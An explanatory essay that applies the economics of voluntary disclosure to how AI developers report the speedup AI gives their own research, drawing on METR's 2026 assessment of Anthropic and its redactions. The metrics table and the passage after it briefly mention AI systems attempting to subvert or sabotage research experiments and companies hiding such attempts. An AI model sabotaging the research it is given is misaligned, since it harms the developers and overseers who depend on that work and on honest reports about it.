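# Voluntary disclosure of AI research speedups: theory, evidence and law

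## What a research speedup is and what a developer knows that others do not

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use those models in their own research. The models write code, help run experiments and grade the output of other models. If this saves researchers enough time, the next model arrives sooner and may save them even more. Investors, competitors and governments have reasons to ask how large the effect is, but only the companies can observe it directly. Outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

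Research speedup information is what a developer knows about how much AI accelerates its own AI research. Voluntary disclosure means releasing private information when no rule requires it. Accounting researchers and economists have long studied whether firms will volunteer what they know, and the answer depends largely on who the audience is and what it can check.

### Labour uplift and progress acceleration

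"Speedup" can refer to either of two quantities that people often confuse. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Progress acceleration is how many times faster model capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines labour uplift with a thought experiment. Suppose a company could make all its staff work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had to take away their AI tools. Its labour uplift is the value of X at which it would be indifferent to the swap. Other definitions give different numbers. Multiplying the number of staff by X is worth much less than multiplying their speed by X, because people have to coordinate. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI gives yet another number, because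 staff with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The share of code that AI writes is hard to convert into any of these measures.

Measuring progress acceleration requires a measure of capability and a period to compare with. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The policy also requires that AI plausibly explain the change, because a company can speed up by buying more computing power.

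The second number is usually much smaller than the first. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026 whose figures are now out of date, guessed that AI made engineering work at the leading developer 1.6 times faster but overall progress only about 1.15 times faster.

### Converting one into the other

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), then estimated the labour uplift that doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

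Her calculation starts with training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers directly improve only the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Let *a* be the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and *g* the factor by which algorithmic progress must speed up. Then:

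*a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) = 2, which gives *g* = 1 + 1/*a*

*g* is 2.5 if algorithms account for two thirds of normal progress and 3 if they account for half. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, and this experiment compute is a separate input from training compute. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. With *L* for labour uplift, *C* for experiment compute relative to its old trend, and *w* for the weight of labour:

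*g* = *L*^*w* × *C*^(1 − *w*)

She gives the two inputs equal weight, so *w* is 0.5, and assumes experiment compute stays on its old trend, so *C* is 1. Labour uplift must then equal the square of *g*. Values of 2 and 3 for *g* give her range of roughly 4 to 9 for labour uplift.

That is the uplift needed at the moment progress doubles. Keeping up the doubled pace takes more, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner while the human workforce grows no faster than before. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be perhaps 10, though she stresses that it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. She pictures a tenfold uplift as a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff have informally put the figure at about 12, though self-reports are weak evidence.

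Her assumptions matter a good deal. Redwood Research prefers two thirds for *a* and 0.55 for *w*, though its essay also treats weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as somewhat plausible. Kwa (2026), a METR note, applies 0.55 to research output alone and leaves out training compute. The table applies the two formulas above to these cases. It keeps experiment compute on its old trend and does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

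| Share of progress from algorithms (*a*) | Weight of labour (*w*) | Labour uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.5 | 9 |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Two thirds | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| Two thirds | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Two thirds | 0.3 | 21 |
| All | 0.55 | 3.5 |

The weight of labour makes the most difference, and nobody outside the companies has good data on it. Anthropic's estimate was far from any of these central cases. In April 2026 it reported a productivity uplift of about 4 from Mythos Preview, and said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research objected that an uplift of 40 would do much more than double progress. Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders could not tell whether the two disagreed about the facts or about what "uplift" meant.

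Two further assumptions do not appear in the table. The first is that experiment compute stays on trend. A company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to give them more compute, and if experiment compute rises in step with labour, the squaring no longer applies and an uplift of 2 to 3 is enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this argument against METR, which had tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. After accounting for the extra compute, he puts AI's share below half.

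The other is that labour can always make up for scarce compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* uses a more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where it equals 1. If it is 0.5, with equal weights and compute still on trend, even unlimited labour could only double the rate of algorithmic progress, so overall progress would less than double. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, which is some evidence for such a limit.

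So Cotra's range could be wrong by a factor of two or more either way. The gap between the two measures is more certain, since it appears whenever compute fails to keep up with labour. On Redwood Research's assumptions, a labour uplift of 4 and a progress acceleration of 1.75 describe the same company, which could truthfully publish whichever number suited it.

### The evidence inside a developer

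Much of what is publicly known about internal evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which released some of the company's data. Staff surveys are the most direct source on labour uplift. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, among other faults.

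Usage logs provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Anthropic uses an AI judge to decide whether its staff's coding sessions succeed without correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. By the company's count, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

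A developer can also count its experiments and record how long each one waits for a machine. These records help estimate the weight of labour in Cotra's formula, because if faster researchers mostly produce a longer queue, then compute is the constraint. Repeating a test on each new model helps too. Anthropic measures how much each one can speed up a small training program, and the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This shows how good the models have become at one well-defined part of research, but it doesn't show how much faster the whole company works.

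The scores of unreleased models matter most for judging progress acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The scores of its internal models rule this out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies also measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the results.

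Compute records show how much computation went to training, experiments and serving customers. Without them, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of more hardware, the point on which Tadepalli and METR differ.

Outsiders can reconstruct part of this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list researcher headcount and the distribution of compute as feasible starting points for work from public sources. Anyone with access can also test released models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did for abilities that bear on AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Outsiders can run trials of uplift too. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older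 Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. However, the trial compares two AI models on a single task, so it does not measure the uplift over working without AI. Developers' staff also often have newer models than the public does.

Outsiders can also infer more from a single published number than its publisher may expect. Kwa took Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI. A Cobb-Douglas function then gives a labour uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps only with code. The estimate changes little when he varies how well coding substitutes for other work, but it is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same functionality, or if much of the new code is barely useful, the true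 uplift could be under 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that Anthropic could at least partly resolve these doubts with its internal data.

Outsiders cannot see the benchmark scores of unreleased models, session logs or detailed compute records unless the developer shares them. The developer therefore knows more than outsiders do, but it does not have an exact figure for its speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, after eleven weeks with internal data, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

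### Who is listening, and what the developer can do

Economists would call the developer a sender, because it has private knowledge and its audiences will act on what it tells them. Three audiences matter most, and each would respond differently to a high speedup figure.

Investors who learned of a speedup would probably pay more for the company, since faster research should lead to better products sooner. Some might hesitate if they expected new regulation to follow. Anthropic told potential investors in its filing for a share listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

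If a developer disclosed a speedup, rivals would learn that automating research is worthwhile and could move staff and compute towards it. Details of how the developer did it would help them more than the speedup figure itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the assessment on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

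Regulators might demand more data or try to slow the company down. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until late, which gives governments a reason to act on early signs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then shift much of it away from research that makes models more capable. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's data.

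The developer has three broad options. It can stay silent, publishing no measure of its speedup. It can disclose selectively, for instance by publishing the rise in lines of code but not the scores of its unreleased models. Or it can report in full, by publishing both labour uplift and progress acceleration, with its methods and enough data for others to test the results, and continuing to do so even when the figures are unfavourable.

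The effect of a disclosure depends largely on what the audience can check. Verifiable information is information that a developer can withhold but not falsify, such as compute records that an auditor can compare with the machines. Cheap talk is a statement that a developer can make freely and nobody can check, such as an executive's remark that the research teams have never moved so fast.

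## Why silence should fail when claims can be checked

Suppose a developer has verifiable information about its speedup and no rule makes it publish. Two economists showed in 1981 that the developer should not be able to pass as average by staying silent, because outsiders will infer that it has bad news. To avoid that inference, every developer with anything better than the worst news has to speak. Economists call this chain of inference unraveling.

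### The argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers cannot see inside, but they know the seller has counted the apples and cannot lie about the number. If the label is blank, a buyer can reason that a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. The same reasoning applies to any number above zero, so the buyer can conclude that the box is empty.

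A vague label doesn't help a seller either. "At least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Likewise, a developer that reports a labour uplift of "more than 2" should expect readers to assume that the uplift is barely more than 2.

Grossman models the seller as a monopolist, so his argument doesn't depend on competition. He thought the competitive case was fairly obvious, since good sellers would want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. The argument also works if the buyers have never dealt with the seller before.

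To apply this to a developer, let *x* be the value to the developer of having its true speedup known, for instance through a higher share price. The developer knows *x*, but outsiders know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The developer receives *x* if it publishes. Otherwise it receives the nondisclosure price, which is the value outsiders assign to a firm that stays silent.

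If all developers stayed silent, outsiders would value each of them at the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent developers are those between 0 and 50, so outsiders value them at 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now do better to publish too, and the value of those still silent falls to 12.5. Each round halves this value, and after seven rounds it is below 1. The rounds are steps in a line of reasoning, so a developer that can follow it to the end publishes straight away.

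The result doesn't depend on how many people disclose at first. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith uses students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and begins with only those above 3.8 revealing theirs. Observers then expect a silent student to have a 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 reveals their average too. That lowers the expectation to 2.45, and the process repeats until it reaches 2.0.

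### The proof

The rounds suggest that silence collapses, and Smith gives a short proof that no stable outcome can stop the collapse partway. A developer gains from silence only if *x* is below the nondisclosure price, so any stable outcome must have a disclosure threshold *T* equal to that price, with silence below it and disclosure above it.

Suppose the threshold *T* is greater than zero. The silent developers are spread evenly between 0 and *T*, so outsiders value silence at *T*/2. But that value has to equal *T*, and *T* = *T*/2 only if *T* is zero, so the threshold cannot be positive.

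The even spread is only a convenience. For any continuous distribution, the average of the values below a threshold is less than the threshold itself:

E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*] < *T*

A developer just below the threshold is always better than the average silent developer, so it has a reason to publish. But full disclosure is stable if outsiders would value an unexpectedly silent developer at 0, because nobody would then gain by going quiet.

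A real developer has surveys, logs and test scores rather than a single number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, covers this case with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and his commission rises with the amount the buyer orders. He could always reveal everything, so he conceals something only if the buyer's estimate of quality will be at least as high as it would be with all the data. But a buyer who understands his strategy cannot overestimate quality on average. Concealment therefore never lowers her estimate and does not raise it on average, so it never raises it. The salesman therefore reveals everything that matters to her decision.

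Milgrom has to rule out one odd outcome, in which the buyer decides to ignore every report, so the salesman says nothing useful. He rules it out on the grounds that a buyer given precise, relevant data would not ignore it.

He also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable pieces as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This looks more like what developers do. Few readers could work through every internal log, so a developer would publish its best few figures even if its readers were perfectly sceptical. Those readers would not be misled, because they would allow for what was missing.

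### What has to be true of the developer and its audience

Apple sellers satisfy the assumptions behind these results easily. AI developers satisfy some of them and not others.

First, outsiders must know that the developer has the information. Milgrom makes the stronger assumption that the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the weaker condition, since it has published staff surveys and given METR access to internal data. If a developer has published nothing, outsiders can be confident that it has compute records and test scores, but not that it has ever used them to estimate its speedup. A developer with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that has made no estimate.

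For silence to fail, disclosure must also have no downside for the company. Compiling the figures should take little work at a company that already surveys its staff and logs their sessions. The larger drawback is that rivals may learn something. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting much of the evidence behind METR's assessment.

The argument applies only to claims that outsiders can check. Grossman means facts that a third party could easily settle, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" does not qualify, mainly because nobody has specified what "best" means. Labour uplift has a similar problem, because it depends on the definition and nobody observes how the same researchers would have worked without AI. Compute records and benchmark scores are easier to check, provided that an auditor can access them. Unraveling should therefore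 work better on the evidence behind a speedup figure than on the figure itself.

The argument also assumes that everyone ranks the news the same way, whether high or low figures count as good. If regulators were the only audience and developers wanted to look slow, the developers with the smallest speedups would publish first, and silence would suggest a very large speedup. This assumption fails when investors and regulators read the same statement, because a high figure then helps a developer with investors and hurts it with regulators.

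This condition can fail even with a single audience, if that audience uses the information to take the sender's gains. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who could prove to a monopolist how much she values a good. If she proves it is worth 80 to her, the monopolist charges 80 and she gains nothing. The paper shows that in situations like this, the possible outcomes range from full disclosure to complete silence. A developer buying computing power could be in the same position, since proof that extra chips greatly speed up its research would give the supplier a reason to charge more.

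The developer and its audience must also agree on what the information means. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter list this assumption alongside free and credible communication in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*. It fits AI research speedups poorly. Anthropic and Redwood Research, for instance, gave very different figures for the uplift needed to double progress. Such disagreement can keep a developer quiet. If its speedup is worth 60 but it expects outsiders to read the evidence as worth 40, it will prefer silence as long as silence is worth 50.

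The argument requires that slightly better news always gets a slightly better response from the audience. Share prices behave roughly like this. But if a regulator can only act or not act, a developer may gain nothing by showing that it is a little better than outsiders think.

The last assumption is that the audience is as sceptical as the theory requires, and on this there is direct evidence.

### How people read silence in practice

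Sellers sometimes volunteer to have their products tested. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) describe an American bureau, founded by fire insurers in 1894, that tested electrical devices for a fee, which helped makers of good ones stand out. But after reviewing research mainly on healthcare, education and finance, they conclude that unraveling often does not occur. They count a seller's own statements as disclosure only if someone can independently verify them, so uncheckable claims do not fully explain the failures.

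Market evidence of this kind does not show which assumption failed. A hospital that withholds its results may think that patients will not notice, or it may have another reason. Laboratory experiments can isolate how the audience responds. In the game used in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender privately learns a number and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers want to guess accurately, while senders want the guess to be high.

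Senders disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones, so unraveling was only partial. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, in both their guesses and their stated beliefs. Senders who withheld more tended to expect more generous guesses, and their expectations were accurate on average. The senders therefore understood the game and stayed silent because it was profitable.

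Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when people didn't get repeated feedback, which matters for research speedups. Buyers of a bad product soon find out, but investors who overestimate a silent developer's speedup may wait months for its next model, and even then they can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from extra computing power.

The film industry provides a test with real money at stake. Studios occasionally release a film without showing it to critics first, which the industry calls a cold opening. Since studios usually do show critics their films, a sceptical moviegoer should infer that a film opened cold is poor. Camerer and Lovallo note that unreviewed films do tend to be below average in quality, so that inference would usually be right.

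Many moviegoers do not seem to infer that a film is likely to be poor when its studio withholds it from critics before release. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that this practice, known as cold opening, was associated with 10 to 30% more domestic box office revenue. Audiences also tended to be disappointed afterwards, as one would expect if they had overestimated the films. However, studios choose which films to withhold, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that those films may differ from others in ways that affect revenue.

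An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, with 856 films, estimated the gain at 15% and found none in foreign markets or DVD sales. That would make sense if the advantage lasts only until reviews and word of mouth spread. The draft also estimated that moviegoers reason one or two steps ahead, far short of the seven rounds needed to bring silence below 1 in the developer example. Yet studios opened only 7% of the films cold, apparently because they thought audiences were more sceptical than they were. The senders in the laboratory judged their receivers more accurately. A developer's choice will depend on how sceptical it thinks its audience is, and it could also misjudge this.

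Moviegoers and laboratory participants are not close stand-ins for professional investors, who have more at stake and can pay analysts to think about what is missing. Still, it is possible to work out how much a partly credulous audience would matter. Suppose a share *n* of the audience takes silence at face value and prices it at 50, while the rest correctly infer that the silent developers average *T*/2. If the nondisclosure price is the weighted average of the two, the threshold satisfies:

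*T* = 50*n* + (1 − *n*) × *T*/2, which gives *T* = 100*n*/(1 + *n*)

If a quarter of the audience is credulous, developers below 20 stay silent. If half is, the threshold rises to about 33. If everyone is, it reaches only 50, because a developer above the average still gains by proving it. A credulous audience can therefore explain silence from a developer whose speedup is worth little, but if a developer with a large and valuable speedup stays silent, one of the other assumptions must have failed.

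## How the cost of informing rivals produces partial disclosure

A developer with a large speedup may stay silent because publishing would help its competitors. The loss a firm suffers when rivals or others use its disclosures against it is called a proprietary cost. When disclosure carries this cost, outsiders can't assume that a silent developer has the worst possible news, so some developers can stay silent without losing all their value.

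### A fixed cost

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia published the standard model of costly disclosure in 1983. Smith teaches a simpler version that leaves out investors' dislike of risk. It adds a cost of publishing, *c*, to the earlier example, where *x*, the value to a developer of having its true speedup known, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A developer that publishes therefore ends up with *x* − *c*.

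A developer publishes only if *x* − *c* is at least the nondisclosure price. At the disclosure threshold *T* the two are equal, and the nondisclosure price is the average value of the developers below *T*:

*T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*]

With an even spread, the right-hand side is *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. If publishing costs 20, the threshold is 40 and the nondisclosure price is 20. A developer worth 30 would like outsiders to know its value, but publishing would leave it with only 10, so it stays silent and is priced at 20.

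The threshold rises twice as fast as the cost because each developer that stops publishing is worth more than those already silent. It therefore raises the average value of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to the next developer. At a cost of 50, the threshold reaches 100 and everyone is silent. Outsiders then value every developer at 50. Even the best developer would gain nothing by proving that it is worth 100, since the cost of disclosure would leave it with 50.

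Developers would be better off on average if none of them could publish. When publishing costs 20, 60% of developers publish, which lowers the average value across all developers by 12. Their disclosures shift value from weak developers to strong ones but leave the average at 50 before that cost. Smith concludes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Society might be better off if the firm did disclose, since rivals may gain from what it reveals.

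### Costs that rise with the news

If the cost of informing rivals is fixed, the developers with the smallest speedups are the first to stay silent. A fixed cost therefore cannot explain why a developer with an exceptional speedup would withhold it while one with a moderate speedup publishes. However, the cost probably rises with the speedup, because rivals have little reason to respond to a speedup of 1.1 but might reorganise their research in response to a speedup of 3.

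Suppose that revealing a value above 80 costs 120 and revealing a lower one costs nothing. No developer above 80 will publish. The silent developers are then those from 0 to *T*, who average *T*/2, and those from 80 to 100, who average 90. A developer at the threshold must be worth exactly the average of everyone silent:

*T* = (*T* × *T*/2 + 20 × 90) / (*T* + 20)

This simplifies to *T*² + 40*T* = 3,600, so *T* is about 43. Developers between 43 and 80 publish, and the other 63% say nothing. A developer worth 100 would stay silent at any cost above about 57, not just at 120, because publishing would leave it with less than the 43 it gets for silence.

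Economists call it pooling when different types of firm behave alike, so that an audience cannot tell them apart. Here the weakest developers pool with the strongest by staying silent. About a third of the silent developers are worth more than 80, so an investor who always treated silence as bad news would undervalue some of the best companies. The weak developers benefit because outsiders value them at 43, when they would otherwise have had to reveal their low value.

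Alfred Wagenhofer found this pattern in a more general model in 1990. As Smith describes it, an outsider can harm the firm and is more likely to do so when the firm's news is good. In some outcomes, the firm discloses only moderate values. If AI developers behave this way, published speedups will understate how fast the fastest companies are moving.

### When a cost does not lead to silence

Developers probably know better than outsiders how much a disclosure would hurt them. They know, for example, how easily a competitor could copy their methods. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, therefore treat the cost as a random quantity that only the firm observes. If *P* is the nondisclosure price, the firm publishes when *x* − *c* is at least *P*, and *P* must satisfy:

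*P* = E[*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*]

Verrecchia's model is the case where *c* is the same for everyone. The framework also covers costs that depend on the news, as in the example where developers above 80 stay silent.

Suppose outsiders can't see each developer's cost of publishing, which is zero for half of developers and 40 for the other half, whatever their speedup. The average cost is still 20. *P* is then about 28, so the first half publish speedups above 28 and the second half only those above 68. In total, 52% of developers publish, compared with 60% when the cost is 20 for everyone. Outsiders have to judge silence less harshly because a silent developer might have a large speedup and a high cost of publishing.

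Some worse news also comes out, because developers worth between 28 and 40 stayed silent when everyone paid 20, but now those that pay nothing publish. This helps explain why companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, which included many negative surprises, and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. But the estimated cost includes anything that makes a manager reluctant to publish, so it does not show that rivals were the reason.

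Bertomeu and colleagues also reject the common claim that any positive cost produces silence. One exception is a cost proportional to the news. If publishing costs a developer 20% of *x*, a developer at any threshold *T* keeps 0.8*T* by publishing and gets only *T*/2 by staying silent, so it publishes, and silence unravels as it would without a cost. If the cost is more than half of *x*, everyone staying silent becomes a stable outcome, because even the best developer would keep less by publishing than the average of 50 it gets by staying silent.

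Full disclosure is also stable in that second case if outsiders would value a silent developer at zero. To choose between the outcomes, Bertomeu and colleagues suppose that a firm can explain its silence, and that outsiders accept the explanation if it makes sense given which firms would want to give it. This favours the outcome in which outsiders value silent firms most highly, so they expect full disclosure only where no other outcome is possible.

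The other exception arises when disastrous news is fairly common. The average silent firm is then so bad that almost any firm would disclose to distinguish itself, even though this informs rivals. This exception probably doesn't apply to research speedups, because the worst likely news is that AI contributes very little.

Greater uncertainty about value encourages disclosure too. If *x* could be anywhere from 0 to 200 and publishing still cost 20, the threshold would remain at 40 and 80% of developers would publish. If speedups become larger and more varied, disclosure should therefore increase, unless the cost of informing rivals grows with them.

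### What a rival could learn

The simplest thing a rival could learn is that automating research is worthwhile. How much this harms the developer depends on what the rival already believes. Smith describes a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which an established firm worries about attracting a new competitor. The firm has little to lose by publishing good news if the competitor will probably enter anyway, but more reason to hide it if the competitor is hesitating.

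The leading AI developers are already pursuing automated AI research. Chan and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. A speedup figure from Anthropic would probably not change OpenAI's direction, but it could affect how much OpenAI invests. Smaller developers might learn more from it.

A rival would gain much more from knowing which workflow to copy. If it knew which stages of training AI handles well, how staff check the AI's work and where backlogs of experiments form, it could skip months of trial and error. A breakdown of the leader's compute between large training runs, experiments and AI agents working inside the company would also help the rival decide how much of its own compute to move to each.

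Good news can also discourage rivals. Smith argues that rivals may cut back when the news is about a firm's own advantages, but expand when it is about opportunities open to everyone. Publishing a speedup may do a company no harm if the speedup depends on a model that only it has, but invites imitation if any strong model would produce the same speedup.

Chan and colleagues rated how sensitive each of their 14 proposed metrics of research automation would be to share. The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements of what companies would lose.

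| Sensitivity | Metrics | Some of the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Scores on tests of AI research ability; staff surveys | Strong scores help with marketing and recruiting; survey answers are subjective and tell rivals little |
| Low to moderate | Trials comparing AI with humans and mixed teams; tests of oversight systems; misalignment tests; gains in compute efficiency; researchers' use of time | Results could embarrass the company, alarm the public or reveal priorities |
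| Moderate | Compute's share of research spending | Shows the structure of spending but no techniques |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research; headcount and staff performance; lists of what AI may do without approval | Could reveal safety problems, security weaknesses or research plans |
| High | AI's role in major decisions; distribution of compute | Exposes strategy, resources and research productivity |

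Only some of these reasons involve rivals. A company might hide an AI's attempt to sabotage an experiment mainly because customers would lose confidence. Chan and colleagues also expect developers with poor compute efficiency to conceal it, an example of the ordinary reluctance to publish bad news.

Still, the ratings match much of what Anthropic has chosen to publish. It released staff survey results, test scores and the eightfold rise in code per engineer, none of which would show a rival how to organise its research. In 2024, by contrast, many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute used for the main stage of training. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report compute distribution and some other sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry.

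### The headline and the evidence behind it

A developer can publish a headline figure and withhold the evidence for it. This keeps the most useful details from rivals but makes the figure harder to believe. An outside evaluator can get around this problem by examining the evidence in private and vouching for the conclusion.

Evaluators can also weaken the incentive to publish evidence. Suppose investors value a developer at 30 if it makes an unsupported claim, 50 if an evaluator vouches for the claim, and 60 if the developer publishes all the evidence, but publishing costs it 20 by informing rivals. The developer does better to publish if there is no evaluator, because it keeps 40 instead of 30, but if there is one, it does better to withhold the evidence and keep 50.

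METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the clearest example so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a small team at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

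The data also included measurements from several stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR that Mowshowitz quotes. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

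METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. On this index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

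The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this drop might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later change look bigger.

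Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgment on benchmark scores and other evidence, some of which is not public. It gives little information about open-ended work, where progress is harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another interviewee thought hiring was probably the largest factor. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on AI's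 share.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers speed up. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which Bot Mutiny summarises as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but not the analysis behind it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". AP (2026) reported the doubled pace to a wide audience on the day the assessment came out.

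Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions. According to Brinsa, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

The proprietary-cost explanation fits most of these choices. Knowing where Anthropic's bottlenecks are could help a rival decide where to put its next staff and chips, while the headline reveals much less. Companies in other industries also redact details from contracts they must file with regulators. Anthropic had the information, since it showed it to METR, and Smith suggests that disclosure costs are the more likely explanation for silence when a company is known to have the information.

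Algorithmic progress is a partial exception. Chan and colleagues gave compute efficiency a low to moderate rating, partly because they expected leading companies to advertise their gains. Yet Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, a very similar measure. Perhaps the estimates revealed which techniques had produced the gains, or perhaps leading companies consider it riskier to publish even the total gain than outsiders assumed.

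METR's review gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic hid evidence that would have weakened the headline, though the theory of unraveling would encourage readers to suspect it. METR saw the redacted material before reaching its conclusion, and Mowshowitz takes its comments to imply that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might have led to disagreement without clearly raising or lowering the estimate.

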